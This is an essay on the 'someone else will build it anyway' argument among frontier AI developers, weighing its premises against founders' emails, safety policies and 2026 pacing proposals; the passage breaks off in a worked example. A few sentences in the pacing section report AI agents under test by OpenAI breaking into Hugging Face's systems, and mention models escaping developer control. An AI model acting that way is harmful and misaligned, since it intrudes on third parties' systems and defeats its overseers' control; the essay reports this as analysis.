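# "Someone else will build it anyway": the replaceability argument among AI developers

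## What the argument says and what it assumes

The replaceability argument is the claim that one developer's restraint changes little, or makes things worse, because others would build the same system anyway. Many people who build advanced artificial intelligence give it as a reason to continue work they call dangerous. Weapons scientists and coal exporters have reasoned the same way. Economists use the term "replacement excuse" for justifying a harmful act by saying that someone else would have done it.

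In AI the argument comes mostly from frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek. All of them compete for the same customers and the same small pool of researchers. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez explains that in every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. So no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them agree that a slowdown would make AI safer. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company, and each country, is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the work.

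### Why fear does not stop them

Several people building advanced AI put the chance of disaster high. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, has estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has put the probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at maybe 5 percent, maybe 50. The Axios article *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), thinks the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade is above 10 percent. These are guesses, and nobody has a way to measure the actual probabilities. Still, the people who made them continue to build AI, even though they would die with everyone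 else.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks why anyone would build something that would kill them too. Ordinary greed does not seem to explain this, since a factory owner who poisons a river can avoid the harm by living upstream.

Fear of a catastrophe gives a developer a reason to stop only to the extent that stopping makes the catastrophe less likely. An engineer might put the chance of extinction at one in five and believe it would still be one in five if she resigned. Her own risk of dying in the catastrophe is then the same whether she stays or leaves, so it gives her no reason to choose either. Her decision depends instead on what does differ, such as the salary, the interesting work, and a place on the winning side if things go well. These are trivial compared with extinction,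 but they decide the matter because nothing weighs against them. A developer's stake in her own survival would normally be an excellent safeguard, but believing she is replaceable disables it, even though she thinks the danger is just as great.

The argument removes her fear as a reason to quit only to the extent that she believes quitting would not change the risk. If she thinks her leaving would reduce the risk even slightly, her life and everyone else's count in the comparison again, and a slight reduction in a risk of that size can outweigh a very good salary. Even if she believes that stopping alone would change nothing, her fear is still a good reason to want everyone to stop together.

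This gives a rough test of whether people who use the argument mean it. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that someone who thought both a Chinese victory and a reckless race would be horrible ought at least to raise the idea of an international treaty. They found the labs' talk about China in mid-2025 hard to reconcile with that. Their complaint is now somewhat out of date. The 1,386 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed coordination first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. However, Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, on OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits.

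Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that this logic is what mainly drives most labs. They put more weight on engineers growing used to risks that would horrify a bridge builder, on unwarranted optimism about favourite solutions, and on people repeating the arguments for danger without quite believing them. They may well be right about the psychology, but that would not settle whether the argument is sound, since people can give a good argument for something they did out of habit.

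### "Changes nothing" and "makes things worse"

The argument has a weak form, that if one developer stops, nothing changes, and a strong form, that if one developer stops, things get worse. People switch between them in conversation, but the two forms support quite different conclusions.

The weak form only removes an objection to building. Someone who accepts it still needs a positive reason to build, which can be any reason at all. Elon Musk's account of why he went into AI is close to a pure example of the weak form. He said that AI was happening whether he took part or not, and that he preferred taking part to watching. The strong form supplies the positive reason, and it makes the threat to survival count in favor of building. If a less careful builder would take my place, then the more I fear a catastrophe, the more reason I have to build, and it would be reckless to resign.

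Both forms of the argument differ from the view that AI is worth the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also holds that the benefits are great and that AI can be built safely, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The replaceability argument matters for developers who would stop if no one else were building AI, since those who think AI is worth the risk don't need it. It is unclear how many developers would stop. A 2023 forum post, *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), urged the labs to declare that they wished they did not have to build it, to explain the special circumstances that forced them to, and to name the observations that would make them consider stopping. One commenter replied that he was not sure the labs had any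 such wish.

### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument rests on some or all of these claims:

1. Others would build it if I did not.
2. They would build it almost as soon.
3. They would be less careful than I am.
4. My taking part does not speed up the race or make it worse.
5. A place at the frontier buys safety or influence that I could not have from outside.

The weak form needs premises 1, 2 and 4. The strong form needs premise 1 and at least one of premises 3 and 5. It also needs the resulting gain to exceed any harm my participation does by hastening the technology or spurring on rivals.

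If nobody else would build the system, both forms of the argument fail. The developer is then pivotal (its own choice decides the outcome), and its stake in survival counts in full. People usually support premise 1 by pointing out that rivals are visibly racing. But a writer for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes many people building AI very fast from a situation in which building very fast is each player's best selfish move. Only in the second case can a developer presume that its rivals would carry on whatever it did, and give up on persuading them. The rivals may be racing because they presume the same about the developer. Even inside the labs, some people doubt the premise. Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* that in November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry to rethink the assumption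 that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) is inevitable. Mathematical models of races also bear on the premise, as do earlier weapons programmes, where historians can now check what the feared rival was doing.

If others would build it much later, stopping delays it, and "my stopping changes nothing" is false. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. On that view even a few months would help, so "almost as soon" has to mean very soon. The strong form can still hold if there is a delay, but only if a careless builder later is worse than a careful one now. The evidence on how long the delay would be is the record of lead time, which is how long the nearest rival needs to match the leading developer.

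Premise 3 covers both the worry that a rival would lose control of its system through carelessness and the worry that it would keep control and use the system badly. Amodei has the second worry in mind when he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. If rivals would be just as careful and well-meaning, the strong form of the argument depends on premise 5 alone. If they would be more careful, a developer improves matters by stopping. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot each be more careful than the other, so at least one of them would be wrong to apply this premise to its closest competitor. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, thought neither company was acting responsibly.

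The argument also assumes that the careless rival is capable. A reckless company elsewhere doesn't support the argument if the company close behind is prudent. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, also on If Anyone Builds It, gives little reason to expect recklessness and incompetence to go together. Its example is xAI, which won a US Defense Department contract in July 2025 while its chatbot was identifying itself as Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares's more basic objection is that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without catastrophe. If they are right, premise 3 could be true without helping the argument, because the extra care would not prevent the catastrophe.

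People who use the argument concede problems with premise 4 more readily than with any other premise. Amodei admits a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since the company has more influence over others when it leads, but leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues more bluntly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence by racing there itself. If that is right, taking part has a downside that the weak form leaves out. It also means that developers can't reliably check premise 2 by using how far behind others are today to estimate how soon they would get there. Rivals can currently learn from the leader, raise money on the strength of its success and hurry because of it. Without the leader, they might be much slower than today's gap suggests.

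Premise 5 concerns what a company gains by being at the frontier. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition makes others copy them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice brought them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. Another answer is that developers have to work with the largest models to learn how to align larger ones. As the 2023 forum post notes, this also requires a reason to think the larger models are coming anyway, so it depends on premise 1. If outsiders could do the same research, or if a company in second place could have the same influence, premise 5 would give no reason to lead. Amodei grants that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason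 not to race for the lead at the same time. Cases in which labs held back give some evidence of how much influence a company loses by doing so.

Even if all five premises are true, it might still be wrong to take part. Most people would not accept "someone else would have robbed him" as an excuse from a mugger, even if it were true. Whether they should accept the equivalent from a developer is a question for moral philosophy. Economists have tested in laboratory experiments whether people behave worse when they have this kind of excuse.

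### Who is speaking

The argument also changes with the person who makes it, because "my stopping" refers to different acts.

A founder is deciding whether the world should have one more frontier lab. Amodei makes the strong claim that a company that behaved as Anthropic meant to could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. Premise 4 is hardest to defend here, because a new lab is by definition another competitor.

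An established company can use the argument when deciding whether to slow down or relax its safety commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic's earlier policy had committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies this collective action problem as the company's main justification for the change. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so for now its claim is a forecast. It has kept some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that competitors are doing the same.

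A company can also apply the argument to how carefully it builds. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even with these conditions, the clause shows how premise 4 can fail, because one lab's careless release becomes a reason for another to take less care. OpenAI's later position does not fit easily with the strong form of the argument. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), the company wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders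 humanity's control. Someone convinced that a worse builder stands ready would have to make an exception for cases where others are about to build it.

An employee can argue that both she and her company are replaceable. In Yudkowsky and Soares's reconstruction, a researcher who sees the danger reasons that if she leaves OpenAI, it will hire someone else, and if OpenAI closed, Google would carry on. The weak form of the argument is most plausible for employees. The strong form also applies if she thinks her successor would care less about safety. People with similar fears still make different decisions. Coxon resigned so as not to contribute to the race, while Hubinger, who publicly agreed with him about the danger, leads safety research at the company he left.

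Governments make the argument about other governments. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. This is partly a different argument, because it concerns national advantage more than total risk. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, treats it as a claim about the self-interest of powerful nations and rejects it on those terms, arguing that it underestimates the risks, overestimates the private benefits and neglects the alternatives to racing. A government is also much harder to replace than an engineer. It can bind every lab on its territory, restrict a rival's supply of chips or open negotiations, so whether others would build it anyway depends partly on what the government itself does.

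## What founders, companies and staff have said

OpenAI began with an email in which Sam Altman set out most of the argument. On 25 May 2015 Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good to him for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would try to recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

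Altman asserts premise 1, that others would build it, and implies premise 3, that Google would handle it worse. He doesn't say how soon Google would have built it alone (premise 2) or whether a second lab would make Google hurry (premise 4). These gaps matter because the claim that somebody would eventually have built advanced AI whatever he did is much easier to defend than the claim he needed, that Google would have built it as early without a well-funded competitor hiring from the same pool.

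### A lab to beat Google

OpenAI's founders thought that pool of talent was tiny. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and research chief, wrote to Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing, and that finding them depended more on top people than on large computing clusters. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes this message and others about the cost of hiring such people. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind, the London lab Google had bought the year before, was about to make his recruits "massive counteroffers", and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind".

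This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the technology was coming anyway. If a few dozen people set the pace, they were difficult to replace, and the field would have slowed if a group of them had declined to build. The founders might have answered that Google already employed enough of them to carry on alone. That is possible, but a claim about Google's staff in 2015 is much more specific than a claim about what humanity will inevitably do.

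Musk also guessed in the same February exchange that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, and added that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This is sensible advice for a company that has already decided to compete, but it biases someone deciding whether to enter a dangerous race, because every overestimate of the rival makes premises 1 and 2 look truer than they are.

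One correspondent did raise premise 4, the claim that taking part does not make the race worse. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published record wrote to Musk that OpenAI's plan to release its work openly was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. In a message to the other founders, Sutskever granted that open publication could help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware build an unsafe system, if capabilities jumped suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. But he said OpenAI would share less as it got closer to building AI, and that openness was the right strategy in the meantime, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". They discussed whether the lab should publish, but not whether its existence would speed up Google.

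By 2017 the plan had become more ambitious. In July Sutskever wrote that, to build safe AGI, OpenAI needed to have the best AI results every year, go from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible, and gain "an overwhelming hardware advantage". The same month Musk forwarded an article about China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and commented, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He thought it might be another reason to change course, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed that the nonprofit should give way to a for-profit company in 2018. OpenAI (2024) published these messages to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit, so the selection serves one side of a lawsuit. Musk's remark is an odd reason to build faster, though, because if China would obtain whatever OpenAI developed, OpenAI's progress was also China's. This counts against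 premise 4.

That September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They added that the company structure under negotiation would let Musk become a dictator too. Musk stopped funding OpenAI until its founders committed to staying, and he resigned as co-chair in February 2018. In under three years the worry that someone worse would build AGI had extended from Google to China and then to Musk, who had helped found OpenAI to prevent that.

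OpenAI's charter, published two months after Musk left, contains a promise that follows from premise 3. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Someone who builds only because the alternative is worse has no reason to continue when the alternative is just as good. Very few companies have put such a promise in writing. But OpenAI judges which projects qualify, and a company has a strong commercial reason to find that its closest competitor does not.

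### The labs that followed

Several of the people who built OpenAI's early language models left and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's fullest early defence of itself, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), rests mainly on premise 5, that a place at the frontier gives a developer something an outsider could not have. It argues that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It concludes that the world needs an institution that can work with large models and also puts safety first.

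Anthropic presented Premise 1 as a forecast. It described rapid progress as the predictable result of using ever more computation for training, and said that it might prefer a transition spread over centuries but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. A few paragraphs later, it said that its founders had done much to produce the trend. In 2019 several of them formulated the "scaling laws", which predict how much better a model gets as its size and training data grow, and the same team then led the work on GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model. Others might have found the same laws within months, but people who infer from a trend that something is inevitable should first subtract their own contribution to it, and Anthropic did not try to.

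Anthropic later put the argument more compactly in the constitution for its model Claude, a document published in January 2026 on how the company wants the model to think and behave. There it reasons that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to developers who care less about safety. This sentence contains premises 1, 3 and 5. Its conclusion depends on the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless, which the company treats as given there.

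Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies all of these systems, gave a more modest version when he left Google in 2023. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he had not. This is the weak form of the argument, since he did not claim that his taking part made anything safer, and by calling it an excuse he half disowned it. He may have been harder to replace than he suggested. He kept working on neural networks through decades when most AI researchers thought them a dead end, and with so few people in the field, losing one could plausibly have delayed progress by years.

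Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called on all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. OpenAI dates the start of Musk's own lab, xAI, to the same month. By 15 May, he was arranging for xAI to fund purchases of processors used to train AI, according to an email published by Internal Tech Emails.

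Musk did not strictly contradict himself. xAI had no system close to GPT-4, so the pause would not have affected it, and a person can want everyone to stop while preparing for the likelihood that they won't. But the companies he asked to wait had an obvious reason to suspect that he wanted time to catch up. When someone who is behind calls for a joint pause, that is weak evidence that he would support one when ahead.

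In eight years, the wish to stop one feared lab from building advanced AI first had helped to produce three more labs. Altman and Musk set up OpenAI as an alternative to Google, former OpenAI staff set up Anthropic as a safer developer, and Musk set up xAI after falling out with OpenAI. Each founder could point to the existing labs as proof that AI was coming, and each new lab gave the next founder further proof. The record is therefore poor evidence for premise 1. Altman's prediction that humanity would build advanced AI has held up well so far, but he and the people he recruited did much of the building, so the prediction's success cannot show what would have happened without them.

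### Rivals in the safety rules

In the 2023 document, Anthropic also said it planned to make commitments, clear to outsiders, to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It published such a policy later that year. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy, dropping the unconditional commitment and saying it would delay development only if it held a significant lead.

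The lead condition turns premise 2 into a rule. A lab that is a year ahead can pause for six months of safety work and still be first, but if it is only three weeks ahead, its rivals would have an equivalent system before that work was well under way. So the rule is coherent, and adopting it is more honest than making a promise the company expected to break. However, the company itself judges how large its lead is. And if the leading labs were within weeks of one another and all adopted the rule, none of them would have to pause, however dangerous their models became.

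Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser version of the rivals clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. DeepMind argues that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole field applies them, and says its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. DeepMind could therefore cite rivals' inaction, whereas OpenAI has to wait for a rival to do something careless.

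This reasoning is sound for some dangers. If thieves can steal an equally capable model from a poorly secured competitor, one company's expensive security does little to keep the capability from criminals. The reasoning is much weaker for dangers that come from the company's own system, because a model that escapes its developer's control does damage whether or not a competitor was careless. The clauses would be easier to defend if the companies applied them only to the first kind of danger.

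A company that says its choices depend on its rivals can also offer to pause if they do. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a market-leading AI company as expecting that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The law makes this offer hard to take up, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products looks like a cartel. An earlier Lawfare article describes labs' fear that cooperating on safety would bring scrutiny from the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission. Until governments remove that fear, a company risks little by promising to stop when everyone else does.

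### From "we cannot stop" to "slow us all down"

Dario Amodei wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". Kahn (2026) dates the essay to 26 January in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei gave two reasons. The formula for building powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. And if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI is worth so much to them and nobody could enforce a deal.

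The first reason supports premise 2, since whatever is simple to build is quick to copy. The second is premise 1 applied to countries. The two are in some tension, because Amodei also wants to deny China advanced chips, which makes sense only if computing power is scarce and other countries can control who gets it. If AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, it is not simple to build undetected, because inspectors could in principle find the chips and the factories that make them. Amodei did allow for slowing down slightly, provided that export controls held autocracies back and gave democracies a few years to be careful. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought the essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.

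Six months later the public argument had changed. On 28 July staff of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for US government help in developing tools to pace AI. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later reached 1,386. Fortune (2026) lists senior signatories including Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

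So some of the people who asked Washington for help had the power to slow their own companies. Their request is consistent with the replaceability argument, which is an argument only against pausing alone, not against pausing together. However, the signatories asked only for the tools to slow development if it became necessary, not for a slowdown itself. People with quite different views of the danger could sign that request.

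The timing was partly due to an accident that month, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to strengthen its defenses. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming intelligence explosion (AI systems building better AI systems ever faster) to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down".

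Amodei wrote in his first pacing essay, on 12 September, that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons for his change of position: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Both reasons concern how dangerous AI is, not whether China would also slow down, which had been central to his case in January. He seems to have changed his mind about how much of its lead the United States should give up for safety.

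The essay also gives a reason for rejecting a pause in 2023 that, unlike the usual explanation, has nothing to do with rivals. Amodei writes that the idea "made little sense" then because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of the day were too weak to teach much about the dangers of later ones, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If this was the real reason, a developer can refuse to pause without believing that it is replaceable, and not every refusal is a case of the replaceability argument.

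Amodei's plan has three steps, and the first is meant to make the other two possible. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it was keeping its commitments, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this alone. Rivals who can't see inside one another's companies have to assume the worst, and Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the key to making promises about the pace of development verifiable. He still applies the replaceability argument in full to China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He also wants tighter limits on chip exports, and protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs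 of a stronger one.

Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that Amodei was right but did not commit xAI to anything. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), he also reshared one of his 2023 posts, adding that he had long been sounding the alarm. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

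In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a general pacing of the frontier. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were the benefits of AI, his belief that it can be built safely, and the need to keep authoritarian states from building it first. Only the last is a form of the replaceability argument. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January to set an example for others.

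A day later, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to the word "infeasible". He argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he thinks it would probably take international coordination too.

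Amodei and Lifland both treat China as the rival that matters. Amodei plans on the assumption that China would continue regardless, while Lifland wants to test that assumption by making an offer. A pause would use up some of the lead he would need if the talks failed. But nobody can find out whether a rival would have stopped by assuming that it wouldn't, and the potential gain is very large if the assumption about China is wrong. That seems to me a good reason to make the offer early, while there is still a lead.

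OpenAI published proposals on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It called for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and for shared standards so that companies do not lose ground by taking more care. OpenAI also complained that it was making consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Its example was the pause of its most capable models in September, which it made "at a real competitive cost". Part of the problem, on this account, is missing information, which is easier to fix than missing goodwill. OpenAI said it would publish its models' progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although rivals could learn something from the figures.

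In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that this was not a natural position for him to be excited about. He said he loved technological acceleration, "but I love people more".

### Words against conduct

All this leaves little doubt that people in the labs believe the argument and act on it. Anthropic and DeepMind have built versions of it into rules that govern their own work, and Altman made it in a private email nine years before a court case exposed it. But Altman was writing to a rich man who feared Google's AI lab and might pay for a competitor, so the argument was his best sales pitch whether or not he believed it.

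Critics also suspect self-interest in the calls for pacing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. It raises the prospect of regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes the rules to protect itself. Large sums are at stake. Outlook India notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share offering and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand.

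Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit this suspicion well. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually want a single federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants federal rules that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied. These policies would cost Anthropic money. They don't rule out self-interest, since large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, and people can have both selfish and unselfish reasons for supporting the same policy. In any case, the motives of the person making the argument don't show whether rivals would really carry on.

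The longest dispute over whether a developer's conduct has matched its words is about whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier. Some people in the AI safety community have said that in the company's early years its leaders gave them the impression that it would not push the frontier of capabilities. They felt misled when Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024 and presented it as better than competing models. Anthropic's written statement was narrower. In its 2023 document, the company said that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun to release it only once the gap between it and the best public models had shrunk.

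That is a statement of wishes and a description of past conduct, with no promise about later models. The same document includes a warning against being so cautious that the most safety-conscious researchers end up working on systems far behind the frontier. So the company can fairly say it announced the trade-off in advance. But anyone who read in 2023 that Anthropic had held back a model to avoid running ahead of the field would naturally have expected it to do so again, and the company benefited from that impression among the people it wanted to hire. By November 2026 Amodei was writing about giving up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of the mission, a sacrifice only a company in the lead can make. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into decisions by pressures that outsiders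 can't easily see.

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that making advanced AI safe might prove essentially impossible. If so, it said, its task would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. It added that it should act as though this might be the case until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a collective stop untenable. If both statements are right, the institutions Anthropic warned would have no means of responding, and Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe in safe AI would remove only one lab out of several. Anyone who takes the 2023 document seriously therefore has a strong reason to want the means of a joint stop to exist before anybody knows whether it will be needed, which is what the staff asked Washington for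 in July.

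## Calculating the difference one lab makes

Anyone who uses the replaceability argument is estimating what would happen in a world where a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic never existed. Nobody can observe that world, but some estimates are better than others. They should measure the lab's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if it takes part and what would happen if it did not. The method comes from people advising graduates on which job to take.

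### Sophie and her replacement

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) describes Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. Such jobs attract many good applicants, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire someone else, perhaps slightly less efficient, who would save nine. Sophie's counterfactual impact is then one life a week. MacAskill does the same subtraction for harmful work. If Sophie became an engineer at a petrochemical company, she would make people worse off only if the company emitted more carbon dioxide with her than with the applicant it would otherwise have hired. The weak form of the replaceability argument applies the same reasoning to AI labs.

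As a formula:

counterfactual impact = what the actor contributes × (1 − substitution rate)

The substitution rate is the share of an actor's output that others would replace if the actor abstained. For Sophie it is 0.9, so her choice affects one life in ten. If it were 1, her choice would make no difference.

MacAskill notes that real replacement can be considerably more complex. One reason, given earlier in Todd's (2012) *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, is that whoever takes Sophie's job gives up another job, which somebody else fills, and so on, so her impact depends on the whole chain. When an AI lab replaces an engineer by hiring from a competitor, the lab has as many engineers as before, but the field still has one fewer. The field makes up the loss only when the chain reaches somebody who would otherwise have worked outside it.

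Todd and MacAskill also founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose early material sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. The charity retracted this view and apologised in 2015. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* points out that the argument shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If the true impact is half what it appears to be, a very harmful job still does a lot of harm. An employer may also fail to find anyone else at the same salary, and its first choice may be much better than its second.

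### How much of a lab others would replace

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* considers how many jobs are added when one more person joins a line of work. The extra worker pushes wages down slightly, so employers hire a little more and some existing workers leave for other industries. The net gain is between zero and one job, and it is half a job if employers and workers respond equally strongly to the change in wages. The gain is close to zero if a rule fixes the number of posts, as with doctors' training places in Britain. It is close to one in very specialised work, because the employer would have struggled to find anybody else.

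The same model gives a substitution rate for a worker who leaves. If an extra worker adds 0.3 of a job, her departure removes 0.3 of a job and others replace the remaining 0.7. Todd, commenting on a blog post by Ben Kuhn, put the number of jobs an extra worker adds in an ordinary market at 0.2 to 0.8, which implies a substitution rate in the same range. Replacement is complete when other workers will fill every gap at the going wage or a rule fixes the number of posts.

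Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* describes firms at the opposite end, which hire everyone who is good enough. If a qualified person turns one of these firms down, it stays smaller. OpenAI's founders thought of AI research this way in 2015, when they believed that a few dozen people mattered. However, another commenter on Kuhn's post argued that firms lower their standard for "good enough" as a field loses people, which makes up for some of the loss.

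When a whole lab abstains, rivals can take up its staff, money and chips, but at different rates. If the lab closed for commercial reasons, competitors would hire many of its researchers within weeks, but researchers who left because they thought the work was wrong would take their skills out of the field. Investors who want a stake in AI can buy into another company, although some are backing a particular team, and an extra billion dollars probably buys less progress at a lab that is already rich. Rivals would probably take up the chips most fully. Manufacturers can't expand quickly, so in the short run the chips that one lab doesn't buy go to its competitors. Over several years, lower demand should lead manufacturers to build fewer factories.

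Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the philanthropic foundation Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has considered what would happen if everyone who shares his fears about AI stayed away from AI companies. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he says rivals would take up all the investment and "a lot of the talent", and progress would slow slightly. Even this estimate, from someone who defends building, implies that the substitution rate is high but less than 1. Economists have tried to measure the rate for coal and oil, but nobody has measured it for AI labs.

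### A worked example of delay

As an illustration, suppose the field is five years away from a dangerous system, one lab supplies 20 percent of the effort, and progress is proportional to effort. Then that lab stops working on it.

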